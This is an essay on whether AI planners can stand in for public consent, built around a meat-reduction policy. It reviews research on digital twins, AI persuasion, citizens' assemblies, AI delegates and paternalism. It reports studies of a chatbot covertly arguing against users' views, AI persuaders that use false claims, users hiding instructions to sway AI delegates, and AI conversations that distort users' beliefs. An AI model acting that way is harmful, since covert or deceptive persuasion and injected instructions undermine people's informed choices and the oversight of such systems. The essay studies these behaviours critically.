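In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test. They gave a language model each person's earlier answers to more than 500 questions, then put new questions to both the person and this "digital twin". The 19 studies covered 164 outcomes, including attitudes toward hiring algorithms and willingness to share a news article. They measured accuracy by dividing the average gap between the two answers by the scale's range and subtracting the result from 1. A twin that answers 6 on a scale of 1 to 7 when the person answers 5 scores 0.83.

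| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with real answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Random answers score 0.629, so 0.748 is only 0.119 better than chance. The earlier answers helped the model tell people apart, but a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between them. For estimating a group's average answer, the twins did about as well as a poll of ten people. Newer models may do better, although Peng and colleagues tried several models and found that the choice made little difference.

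The twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of LLM-based Public Opinion Simulation* (2025) found something similar in China, where one model predicted attitudes to capitalism badly, mainly because it misjudged people with low incomes or no degree. A meat tax would take a larger share of a poor household's budget, so a simulated poll about the tax could be least reliable for the people it would affect most.

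In *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared six models' simulated answers to 20 climate questions with the real answers of 978 Americans. The simulated answers varied 27.9% less than the real ones. The models generally made unconcerned groups look more concerned and concerned groups less so, but they made very conservative people look even less concerned than they were. They also portrayed women as more worried than men in every racial group, which was false for the Black Americans surveyed.

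Another distortion could favour the meat plan. In *Greener Than Humans?*, Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026) put questions from a German environmental survey to 31 models without assigning them a persona. Nineteen scored above the average German on both environmental concern and environmental beliefs. Peng and colleagues found that their twins' answers were closer to the model's default answers than to the real people's. If both findings hold for a poll on meat, some of the measured support would come from the model.

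Giving a model more detail about the people it simulates doesn't necessarily make its answers more accurate. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) tested two small models on 42 questions in 30 European countries. Naming the country raised the typical correlation between simulated and real national averages from about zero to 0.52, but adding personal details brought no consistent gain. Within countries, the simulated answers were almost unrelated to the real ones. Averaging the figures from a country's neighbours, without any AI, estimated its national averages with less than a third of the simulation's error.

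A planner that needs only totals can ask a model to estimate them directly. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, asked a model what percentage of a group would choose each answer to 84 policy questions. In 77% of cases, these estimates were closer to the real distribution than estimates made by simulating the group's members one by one.

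Totals are not enough for the rules that protect united minorities, though. Suppose 40% of residents reject a meat tax and 40% reject farm closures. If the same people reject both, 60% of residents accept both measures, but if the two groups don't overlap, only 20% do. A simulated public could get both totals right without showing how much the groups overlap. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, tested for this problem by measuring how far real people's full sets of 100 answers were from those of the nearest simulated person. All six models left some real people without a close match. In the main tests, the models did worse than a crude program that drew each answer separately from the real totals.

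### Would a perfect forecast be a yes?

If better models removed these errors and a planner could predict every resident's answer, asking the residents might seem pointless.

Someone who takes a neighbour's bicycle without asking does not have her permission, even if he correctly predicts that she would have lent it. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) explains the difference by describing consent as an act with moral force. Consent allows another person to do something that would otherwise be off limits, whereas a forecast only describes what someone would do. Asking also lets the owner set conditions, such as having the bicycle back by six. Residents might likewise agree to a meat tax only if the canteens improved first, and a forecast of their answer to the original plan would miss that condition.

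Medicine has a stronger case for prediction, because an unconscious patient can't answer. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, propose using AI to estimate what such a patient would want. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, distinguishes two meanings of autonomy. A good prediction helps if autonomy is authenticity, meaning that the decision fits the patient's values. But if autonomy is sovereignty, meaning that she makes the decision herself, neither a prediction nor a relative's guess can provide it.

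Critics of an earlier design objected that it would treat patients according to their age, race or income. In response, the personalised version would learn from the patient's own digital records, as *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* explains. The Columbia results give some reason for doubt, because twins with 500 personal answers were no more accurate than those with only demographic facts.

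Residents are awake, so this justification does not apply to the meat plan. A planner might reasonably rely on a forecast instead of asking when the decision is trivial and asking would take more effort than the decision is worth, as with moving a dish from Tuesday to Thursday. For larger decisions, being confident that residents would say yes is a good reason to ask them.

A prediction that residents will say no is not a refusal either. The planner can use it to look for a better plan, but dropping the option without telling anyone would take the decision away from them.

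Publishing the forecast could change the answer too. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) found that a supposed AI prediction can lead people to give up a guaranteed reward, even though the AI systems in the experiments made no predictions. If residents read that 70% of people like them will accept the meat plan, some may accept it for that reason, and the forecast will look more accurate than it was.

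### What people would agree to if they knew more

Most residents have never studied farm emissions, so a planner might set aside the answers they would give now and ask what they would accept if they were informed and reasoned well.

Some of the most influential moral philosophy of the last century uses imagined agreement of this sort. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued that fair principles for a society are the ones people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, talents or beliefs. Someone who might turn out to be a cattle farmer or a hospital patient has reason to consider how the rules would treat both. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon held that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any principles that nobody could reasonably reject.

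Suppose the meat plan costs each of 200 farmers $30,000 a year. A second version compensates them in full by charging each of a million residents $6 a year. Both versions cost $6 million a year, so a planner that only adds up costs has no reason to prefer either. Under Scanlon's test, a farmer can reasonably reject the first version because each resident would pay so little under the second. No resident has nearly as strong an objection to the second version.

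Hypothetical agreement can be fairer than actual agreement. Poor farmers might sign a bad contract because they need the money this month, and people who aren't yet born can't sign one at all. Testing an agreement by what each of them could reasonably reject gives them some protection that a real negotiation would not.

Ronald Dworkin made the classic objection in a 1973 essay on Rawls, where he wrote that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Suppose he owns a painting and, not knowing its value, would sell it for $100 on Monday. On Tuesday he learns that it is worth much more. Nobody can make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday on the grounds that he would have agreed on Monday.

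Dworkin was ignorant on Monday, but his objection also applies when the planner imagines people who know everything relevant. If people would agree to something, they would have reasons for agreeing, and those reasons provide all the justification. Compensation is fairer because $30,000 is a large loss and $6 is a small one, and adding that everyone "would agree" to it gives no further reason. Rawls could accept much of this. He used the imagined choice to work out which principles are fair, and didn't claim that anyone had actually agreed to them. Used in this way, hypothetical agreement can support a plan's legitimacy, but it doesn't supply consent.

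A planner that reports what informed and rational people would accept can also easily dismiss objectors. The cattle farmer may follow every step of the argument and still refuse. If the planner takes that refusal as evidence that the farmer is uninformed or irrational, no refusal can ever count against the plan.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI risk researcher and writer, proposed that a very powerful AI act on a form of hypothetical agreement. The AI would estimate what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster", were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would act where these extrapolated wishes agreed.

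His simplest example is a man called Fred, who must choose between two boxes. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. An assistant could give him box A, as he asked, or box B, which contains what he wants. Most people would want the assistant to at least mention box B.

Diet is a harder case because extra knowledge could change what people want as well as how they try to get it. Yudkowsky anticipated part of this problem and proposed tracking how uncertain the extrapolation is, how much a person's wishes conflict with one another, and how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. He also wanted the system to require much stronger evidence to impose a particular outcome than to prevent one that people would regret. A planner following this rule might warn residents against a disastrous plan, but it could rarely justify halving their meat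 consumption for them.

Critics have questioned whether such an extrapolation has a definite answer. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), written before Yudkowsky's proposal, David Sobel doubted that one person could fully appreciate every life she might lead, because living one changes how she would experience another. After ten years as a vegetarian, for example, someone may no longer be able to judge how much she used to value eating steak. The result could then depend on the order in which the AI models her learning things.

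In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom discussed whose wishes the AI should extrapolate, and these might include the wishes of animals. Including cattle would presumably change the AI's conclusion about whether people should eat meat.

Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt proposed in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012) that people combine their values themselves, with help from technology, instead of having software extrapolate and combine them. This is closer to consent because participants can see the result and object to it.

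It would also be easier to check. Researchers found the weaknesses of digital twins by asking the real people the same questions. Nobody can survey a resident who knows everything relevant and has thought about it for a century, so an AI could get her answer badly wrong without anyone being able to tell.

### Bringing people round

A planner could also try to persuade residents, and language models are now very good at persuasion. If the planner succeeds, residents actually agree, so persuasion comes closer to consent than predicted or hypothetical agreement does.

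*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which AI and humans tried to persuade a total of 6,923 people. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The AI moved their ratings 4.6 points further than debaters did, even though the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions, helped choose the topics and researched them in advance. Among people who started out opposed, 48% ended up in favour after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of human persuaders. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to the AI raised the average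 donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

When the researchers contacted people again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Those participants knew they were having a conversation about policy. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people don't know a chatbot is trying to persuade them. They built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, it quietly argued against some voters' views on universal basic income (regular government payments to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary version and then had one openly persuasive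 conversation.

The covert campaign moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, and the true effect could be zero, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. The covert campaign had few chances to persuade people. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot, it never mentioned basic income to 40% of its users. When it did, it devoted a median of 54 words to the subject, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users of the covert chatbot also rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

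This is reassuring about secret campaigns, at least on one issue that few Americans feel strongly about, but less reassuring about a planner. When a government chatbot explains the meat plan to residents, they are already paying attention to the subject, so the situation is much more like the open conversation.

Suppose 45% of residents support the plan. If a conversation added 21 points, 66% would vote for it that evening. If the effect then faded as it did in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, about 3 points would remain after ten months, and the plan would lose with 48%. The two experiments differ too much for this to be a prediction. Still, a government might be able to decide the result by choosing when to hold the vote.

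A planner might first test its arguments on simulated residents. In *Simulating Persuasive Dialogues on Meat Reduction with Generative Agents* (2025), one language model tried to persuade another, playing a meat-eater, to eat less meat. The more stubborn character's intention to do so fell at first, then began to rise after about three rounds. Such tests could be badly misleading. *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (2025) reports that attempts to promote greener behaviour shifted simulated people's attitudes but barely changed those of real participants.

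### Informing people and manufacturing their consent

Persuasion by itself doesn't invalidate consent. A doctor who convinces a frightened patient to have a necessary operation has usually helped her. Walter Lippmann wrote about the "manufacture of consent" in *Public Opinion* (1922), and it has been hard since then to say what separates manufacturing consent from explaining things well.

Persuasion must be truthful for the resulting agreement to count as consent, but truthfulness isn't enough, because an argument can use only accurate claims and still mislead by omission (AIhub, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction*, 2026). A planner could truthfully tell residents that less beef would mean cheaper grain without mentioning that fruit and vegetables might become more expensive.

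Requiring openness about the purpose rules out the covert chatbot, which relied on concealment, and some nudges. But an openly persuasive conversation can still leave people misinformed. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how far people's views moved, and that false claims persuaded about as well as true ones. People were almost entirely unable to tell when their partner was making things up. A rise in support after a conversation is therefore not evidence that residents understand the plan better.

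The length and speed of the AI's replies, which averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, also mattered. When the researchers limited the AI to a human debater's length and pace, it lost its advantage over debaters who had trained against it. They suggest that long, rapid messages may leave people less opportunity to think of counterarguments. If so, part of the extra agreement came from people having too little time to object.

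The experiment on basic income suggests a more useful test. In the open conversation, people heard arguments against whatever they already believed, and supporters turned against the payment while opponents moved towards it. They can't all have been moving towards the view they would hold if fully informed. A planner could have one AI argue for the meat plan with half of a test group and against it with the other half. If each half moves towards the side it heard, the conversations are measuring the AI's skill at persuasion. If both halves end up with roughly the same view, that view probably owes more to what they learned.

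Few governments would voluntarily run the second half of that test, and a planner that scores better when people agree would have even less reason to run it.

### Citizens' assemblies on meat

Deliberation is the most promising remedy, because it gives people time, evidence from several sides and a chance to hear one another's objections. In a citizens' assembly, organisers choose members by lottery and adjust the selection so that the group resembles the population in traits such as age, education and region. Members question experts, discuss the options and vote.

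Six House of Commons committees commissioned Climate Assembly UK, which had just over 100 members and met over six weekends in 2020. Its organisers balanced the membership by factors including how worried people were about climate change. About a third of the members examined food and land use in detail. They supported cutting meat and dairy consumption by 20% to 40%, but wanted the change to be voluntary, with an emphasis on education.

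These members had more control than the CCC's later panel, which took the cut in meat as given. They accepted a substantial reduction but rejected compulsion, a distinction that a poll on a single number would miss. A government that cited their 40% to justify rationing would therefore be misusing the figure.

However, about 35 people is a small group. If 60% of a perfectly random group of 35 support a measure, support in the whole population could plausibly be from 44% to 76%. With 150 members, the range narrows to between 52% and 68%. Estimates from real assemblies are less certain, because most people invited do not reply.

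France's Citizens' Convention for Climate brought together 150 members from October 2019 to June 2020 to find ways of cutting emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass its proposals on "without filter" to parliament, a referendum or the ministries. The convention produced 149 proposals, including a daily vegetarian option in canteens that offer a choice of meals. Macron rejected three almost at once. The climate law of 2021 required the daily option only in canteens run by the state and its public bodies, and it made a weekly vegetarian menu permanent in schools. The members gave the government's response to their work an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

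One proposal Macron rejected would have lowered the motorway speed limit from 130 to 110 kilometres an hour. About 60% of the members had voted for it, but polls at the time found roughly three quarters of the French public against it. Hearing months of evidence may have changed the members' minds, or people who cared about the climate may have been more willing to join. Either way, the members' vote was a poor guide to whether the public agreed.

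### AI mediators and delegates

An assembly of 150 people is expensive, and a region can't include all its residents in one. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to make deliberation cheaper in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Their system, the "Habermas Machine", is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that legitimate rules are those people could accept after free and equal discussion.

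Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question. A language model drafts several statements meant to express the group's common view, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses those predictions to simulate an election and shows the group the leading drafts. The members criticise the winner, and the system revises it.

Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. Predicting people's preferences does no harm here, because the AI uses the predictions only to select which drafts the members see, and the members then judge the drafts themselves.

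People can agree with a statement without consenting to a plan for acting on it. A group could unanimously endorse "we should eat more sustainably and treat farmers fairly" and then split over a meat tax. A system that searches for wording everyone likes may tend to leave out what they disagree about.

More recent proposals would have AI take part on people's behalf. *Habermolt* (2026) describes delegating deliberation to AI representatives so that residents needn't attend. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) points out that a digital twin can extend a citizen's participation only if it represents her preferences accurately, and the twins tested so far often don't. The paper also studies how participants could sway a deliberation between AI systems by hiding instructions in the text they submit.

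*One Person, One Bot* (2025) offers a better model, in which people employ an AI delegate as they would hire a lawyer. A lawyer can sign a contract for a client without thinking as the client does, because the client has given her that power and can take it back. On this view, a delegate's vote for the meat plan could count as the resident's consent only if she had knowingly authorised it to decide matters of that kind. Letting an AI manage her shopping would not give it that authority.

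*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that AI shouldn't replace voting, even though a sophisticated system might eventually predict the public's wishes more accurately than a ballot does. Citizens can see that each of them has one vote and how the count works. They couldn't see anything equivalent inside an AI system, so they would lose their equal control over the decision and a clear way to contest it.

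### The people who were not in the room

The political philosopher Cristina Lafont makes the main objection to assemblies in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). An assembly is supposed to be valuable because its members resemble the public and have thought harder than the public has. But the more the members' views change as they learn, the less those views resemble everyone else's. Asking other citizens to accept the result means asking them to defer to people they didn't choose and can't remove, because of discussions they never heard.

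People often defer to juries, as defenders point out, but a jury applies a law that a parliament has already passed, and it decides one case. A panel that approved halving meat consumption would set a rule for everyone. Members of parliament also set such rules without asking each citizen, but voters chose them and can vote them out.

Lafont still sees a use for assemblies. Their conclusions can show the public where its present opinion differs from what similar people thought after hearing the evidence, which gives others a reason to look at the evidence too. The public can then decide. In Ireland, 64% of an assembly of 99 citizens voted to recommend allowing abortion without restriction as to reason. In the 2018 referendum, 66% of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. The assembly influenced the question and the debate, but the authority for the change came from the referendum.

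Oregon gives panels a more modest role. For some ballot measures, around two dozen randomly chosen voters have spent several days questioning both campaigns and outside experts, then written a page of key facts and arguments for and against the measure. The state printed that page in the pamphlet it sends to every voter. A region could do the same with the meat plan, and any resident who found the panel's arguments unconvincing could vote no.

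## When is a recommendation paternalistic?

Suppose residents vote down the plan to halve meat consumption, but the region's planner keeps recommending that they eat less meat, now for their heart health. Nobody has to follow the recommendation, but some residents will feel that the government is treating them like children. People usually call this paternalism, though philosophers disagree about whether advice alone can be paternalistic.

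### Two definitions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* is by Gerald Dworkin (not the Ronald Dworkin who wrote about hypothetical contracts). On his definition, one person acts paternalistically towards another when:

- the act interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy
- the other person has not consented to it
- the only reason for it is a belief that it will be good for the other person.

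A solution can lack consent even if nobody has refused it. The Bristol students did not know that researchers had rearranged their menus, so they had not consented any more than a diner who complained had.

Jonathan Quong's definition of paternalism does not require interference with liberty. It has two parts, which Begon quotes in *Recent Work on: Paternalism*. One person tries to improve another's welfare, interests or values in a decision the other faces, and does so because of a negative judgement about the other's ability to decide well, even with the relevant information. Quong gives the example of refusing to lend someone £50 for fear that they would spend it on heroin. It is hard to see how this interferes with the would-be borrower's liberty, since lenders may do what they like with their own money, but the refusal certainly rests on such a judgement.

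The two definitions disagree about advice. The 2014 revision of Dworkin's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people normally contrast paternalism with giving information and good arguments. For Quong, it depends on why the adviser gives them. Applied to meat, the definitions give these results:

| What the government does | Gerald Dworkin | Quong |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes the health risks of red meat because few residents have heard of them | Not paternalistic | Not paternalistic |
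| Repeats the warning every week because it thinks residents lack willpower | Not paternalistic | Paternalistic |
| Withholds a study showing that a little meat is harmless, because residents would treat it as an excuse | Paternalistic, if residents have a right to see it | Paternalistic |
| Bans beef in canteens because diners choose badly for their hearts | Paternalistic | Paternalistic |
| Taxes beef because its emissions harm other people | Not paternalistic | Not paternalistic |

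Publishing the risks isn't paternalistic even on Quong's account, because he doesn't regard blameless ignorance as a failing. The weekly reminder is different because it implies that residents know the risks but can't be trusted to act on them.

George Tsai, whose work Begon also discusses, argues that giving someone good reasons can still be paternalistic if it pre-empts their own deliberation. This is a realistic worry about an AI planner, which can give a council a complete argument seconds after someone raises a question. A councillor who wanted to think the question through before hearing an argument would lose the chance to do so.

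Both definitions depend on motives. A planner probably has none, but its designers and the officials who commission its reports do. A report with a single option is paternalistic under Quong's definition if officials shortened the list because they thought residents would pick the wrong plan, but not if they ran out of computing time. A reader can't tell which happened, so Quong's definition is hard to apply from outside. It still seems closer to what the residents are complaining about, since people can feel insulted without losing any options.

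### The eater's good and other people's

A recommendation to eat less meat appeals to the eater's own good if the reason given is heart health. If the reason is the climate, it appeals to preventing harm to others, so it is not paternalistic under either definition, even as a law. Imposing it could still be illegitimate for reasons other than paternalism. For example, the government might have no authority over diets, or it might tax emissions from beef but not from cement.

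Seana Shiffrin instead defines paternalism as substituting one's own judgement for another person's on matters within that person's legitimate control, whoever benefits. Her example is a park ranger who stops a climber because an accident would leave the climber's spouse grief-stricken. Begon reports that few people share the intuition that this is paternalistic. Even if Shiffrin is right, the emissions from a person's diet are hardly a private matter, because they help to flood other people's coasts.

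The people a rule restricts may not be the people it protects. Dworkin compares a ban on making cigarettes with a ban on polluting the air. Both restrict manufacturers to protect others, but only the cigarette ban is paternalistic, because informed smokers have accepted the risk and people breathing the air have not. The same limit on cattle herds would resemble the cigarette ban if the government wanted to protect beef-eaters' hearts, and the pollution ban if it wanted to reduce methane.

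Most campaigns for eating less meat appeal to both the eater's own good and the good of others. Dworkin asks whether it is too strict to call a measure paternalistic only when the person's own good is the sole reason for it, since a legislature might pass a law for paternalistic reasons even when it had sufficient reasons of other kinds. A planner can calculate whether the benefits to others are sufficient to justify a recommendation, provided its designers have kept them separate from the benefits to the person.

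### Adding health to climate

The Bristol researchers combined them in one score, so a menu could win by sparing the climate or by sparing the diners' arteries. In a canteen the stakes are low, but the same method can mislead a government that is considering a tax. Here is an invented comparison, in millions of dollars a year:

| | Meat tax | Better feed and manure storage |
|---|---|---|
| Climate benefit to other people | 40 | 70 |
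| Health benefit to the eaters | 100 | 0 |
| Cost to residents | −80 | −40 |
| Total | 60 | 30 |
| Total without the eaters' health | −40 | 30 |

The planner ranks the meat tax first. If ministers announced it as a climate policy, they would misdescribe it, because the tax does more harm than good unless the health benefits to meat eaters are counted. Residents who objected would be told they were putting their diet before other people's safety, even though most of the benefit the planner counted was to their own health.

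Some health benefits go to other people, such as the taxpayers who pay for hospitals. If these people received 15 of the 100, the tax would still lose 25. It would beat the alternative only if more than 70 of the 100 went to people other than the eaters. This argument needs a limit, because in a country with public healthcare almost any risky habit, including skiing, costs somebody else money.

The government should still include the health figure in its case for the tax, because residents deciding whether to accept it would want to know that the tax might add years to their lives. But the figure is a poor reason to overrule them if they say no.

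Climate scenarios that use the EAT-Lancet diet mix climate and health grounds less visibly, because the diet's figures come from health evidence alone. A government that adopted the whole diet for the climate would also be telling people what to eat for their own health, including how many nuts.

### Nudges and defaults

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed improving people's choices with nudges, which change how options are presented so that people predictably choose differently, without forbidding any option or significantly changing economic incentives. A school might put fruit at eye level, or an employer might enrol staff in a pension unless they opt out. They call this "libertarian paternalism". It is libertarian because every option remains, and paternalist because it aims to make people better off by their own standards.

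Dworkin replies that without interference, "benevolence" would describe it just as well. Quong's definition probably covers many nudges, since Thaler and Sunstein start from the premise that people make decisions badly.

A canteen that serves the vegetarian meal to everyone who doesn't ask for meat is nudging its diners. The Oxford trial went further than a nudge, because it replaced a meat dish and so removed an option. A vegetarian default adopted for the climate is not paternalistic, even in Thaler and Sunstein's loose sense, because it is meant to benefit people other than the diner.

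Critics say that many nudges manipulate people. Defaults work because people tend to stick with what they are given, often without noticing. If diners are capable of choosing for themselves, a canteen manager who thinks they should eat less meat could just tell them why. Defenders answer that no arrangement is neutral, because the food has to go somewhere and even placing it at random would influence people.

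A canteen has to choose some arrangement, but that doesn't justify choosing the one that makes the best use of people's inattention. The canteen could better defend its choice by telling diners about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study of end-of-life care in which a default was just as effective when people knew that someone had chosen it for its effectiveness. If that also holds for lunch, putting up a sign wouldn't make the arrangement less effective. The entry also considers a test by which a nudge limits a person's autonomy if she would reject its influence once she knew about it and it would then stop working. A sign would let each diner apply that test herself.

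Counting complaints would be a less reliable check, because some objections to a vegetarian default will really be objections to vegetarianism. In experiments by Fox and Tannenbaum, people on the political left mostly supported nudges illustrated with left-wing aims and opposed the same nudges illustrated with right-wing ones, and people on the right did the reverse.

Planners nudge their readers too, whether or not anyone intends it, through the order and wording of their plans. One plan has to come first on the list, and the same plan can be described as "halving meat consumption" or "keeping half of the meat". Wording affects even serious decisions. For example, patients are more likely to choose an operation when told that 90% survive it than when told that 10% die.

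### When is overriding someone justified?

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, offer a formal account of how AI systems can help or wrong a person. They represent her freedom as a set Q of possible lives, and her considered values as a function v that rates each life on several goals without adding the ratings together. Her best lives, M(Q, v), are the Pareto front across those goals. If an AI system or another person changes her options from Q to Q′, the change is permissible only if

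for every life b in M(Q, v), there is a life b′ in Q′ with v(b′) ≥ v(b) on every goal.

(A separate condition protects her access to basic capabilities such as health and practical reason.)

Suppose Rosa cares about her health and about keeping up her family's cooking. A life with beef stew every Sunday scores 5 for health and 9 for cooking, and a vegetarian life scores 8 and 4. Neither beats the other on both goals, so both are among her best lives. The government then bans beef and improves the supply of vegetables, which raises the vegetarian life to 9 and 4. A planner that counted health double and added the two scores would report an improvement, from 20 to 22. But the ban fails London and Heidari's condition, because no life still open to Rosa scores 9 for family cooking.

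Their example of justified paternalism involves two friends on a subway platform. One is so absorbed in conversation that he steps onto the wrong train, and the other pulls him off. She knows where he wants to go, he doesn't realise his mistake, she has no time to explain, and a tug on the hand is a small burden. Limiting someone's options for his own good is unjustified if any of the following is true:

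- the helper has misjudged his goals and values
- he is acting on informed and considered values, not in ignorance
- the helper could have given him the relevant information instead
- the means impose a greater burden than the risk they avert.

A meat tax justified by residents' own health would almost always fail this test. A government has months to explain the risks, whereas the friend on the platform had only seconds. A tax also applies to everyone, including people who understand the risks and still prefer to eat meat.

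An obvious objection is that the test does little for people who know the facts, want to eat less meat and keep failing. Sarah Conly, in *Against Autonomy* (2012), defends coercive paternalism, arguing that people are so often irrational in pursuing their own goals. London and Heidari partly answer this by pointing out that people can arrange to restrict themselves. They describe software that someone installs before a night out to stop herself sending messages while drunk. A resident could likewise set a canteen's ordering app to hide the burgers for a month, without affecting what anyone else can order. This doesn't help people who would never change the setting, and Conly could reply that they need help the most.

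London and Heidari don't intend anyone to automate their criteria. They warn that people who act for someone else's good are likely to be overconfident about what that person values. A planner that estimated v for a million strangers would have the same problem with each of them.

### What people accept from AI systems

In *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS*, a paper at the information-systems conference ICIS, Mihale-Wilson (2025) studied how 305 participants responded to AI assistants with different degrees of initiative in 23 everyday scenarios. Participants broadly accepted mild steering but consistently resisted assistants that acted entirely on their own. But they didn't always see these fully autonomous actions as reducing their own autonomy. They may have objected for another reason, such as fear of mistakes, so asking only whether they felt in control would have missed part of their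 resistance. Accepting a helpful reminder from an assistant is also very different from accepting a planner's advice to tax dinner.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's AI system Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for three ways a conversation could disempower someone. It could distort her beliefs about reality, or she could hand over her moral judgements or value-laden decisions to the AI. Severe potential for disempowerment was rare. The most common type, the potential to distort beliefs, appeared at a severe level in 0.076% of conversations, although that would be about 76,000 a day for a service with 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, 5% about health, and under 1% about software. Users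 mostly invited this, with questions such as "what should I do", and often accepted the answer word for word.

The researchers checked whether users minded by looking at a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower received higher approval than average, for all three types. Approval was well below average when there were signs that someone had actually acted or judged against her own values, often because she said she regretted it. But it was above average when someone had adopted a false belief, presumably because she didn't know it was false.

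The study doesn't show that people approved of a conversation because it was disempowering. The ratings come only from people who chose to give them, they cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more restrained answer. Another Claude model classified the conversations and came within one level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

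People's satisfaction with an AI planner is weak evidence that it treats them with respect. Suppose a region tests two versions of its planner. One tells residents what to eat, and 85% approve. The other sets out the choices and asks what matters to them, and 75% approve. This difference wouldn't show that the first version treats people better, because the extra approval could come from residents' relief at not having to decide, or from the pleasure of hearing that they were right all along.

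High approval doesn't prove that a recommendation was disrespectful. Sharma and colleagues allow that people may have a robust wish to defer, and someone who knowingly leaves her diet to a doctor hasn't necessarily lost control of it. But a thumbs up doesn't distinguish her from someone who has. It would be more informative to ask residents some months later whether they regret the choice, and whether they can name an option they turned down and say why.

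If developers trained a system on raw approval, they might reward it for taking decisions away from people. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores possible answers during training, on 360 prompts they had designed to elicit disempowering answers from an AI. Selecting the answers it scored highest did not much change how common disempowering answers were, so the preference model did not correct the problem, but it did not clearly worsen it either.

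Even good advice may leave people less able to decide without it. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) cite a study in which students gave useful feedback on one another's work with the help of AI prompts, then wrote shorter, more generic comments once the prompts were removed. They also argue that relying on such systems can gradually change what people value. After ten years with the same planner, a council might struggle to notice what the planner's objective left out.

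### What the developers' rules say

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for how their models should behave. The first version of OpenAI's rules, announced in *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind". In the April edition of the *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI said it preferred to make as many instructions as possible easy to override, partly to "avoid being paternalistic". In the October edition (2025), it aims to maximise users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible. OpenAI again listed respect for users' freedom among the framework's purposes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026).

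Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. According to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), the company trains Claude to be "broadly good" and to reason about what that means in different circumstances. Anthropic's Amanda Askell told Axios that people across cultures share some ethical views, including that "we like people looking out for us without being paternalistic". Most people would probably agree, but they might disagree about which remarks count as looking out for them, such as a comment on their cholesterol.

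OpenAI's statements about autonomy concern users, and the user of a regional planner is a minister or an official. The residents who would pay the meat tax may never use the planner. An AI system could fully respect a minister's autonomy by helping to design a tax that overrides everyone else's. A principle of maximising users' autonomy doesn't protect people who aren't users, though other rules, such as those against causing harm, might.

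### The adviser who says too little

An adviser who worries about being paternalistic may decide to keep quiet. Suppose the designers remove the meat plan from the planner's reports because residents have already voted against it and officials don't want to lecture them. Ministers then never learn how much is lost by refusing the plan, and residents can't reconsider if the loss grows.

Withholding information can also be paternalistic. One of Dworkin's standard examples is a doctor who hides a diagnosis to spare the patient, and London and Heidari say that filtering what someone knows to steer her choice is deception. Leaving out the meat plan merely to be polite is not paternalistic, but it still keeps the information from ministers and residents.

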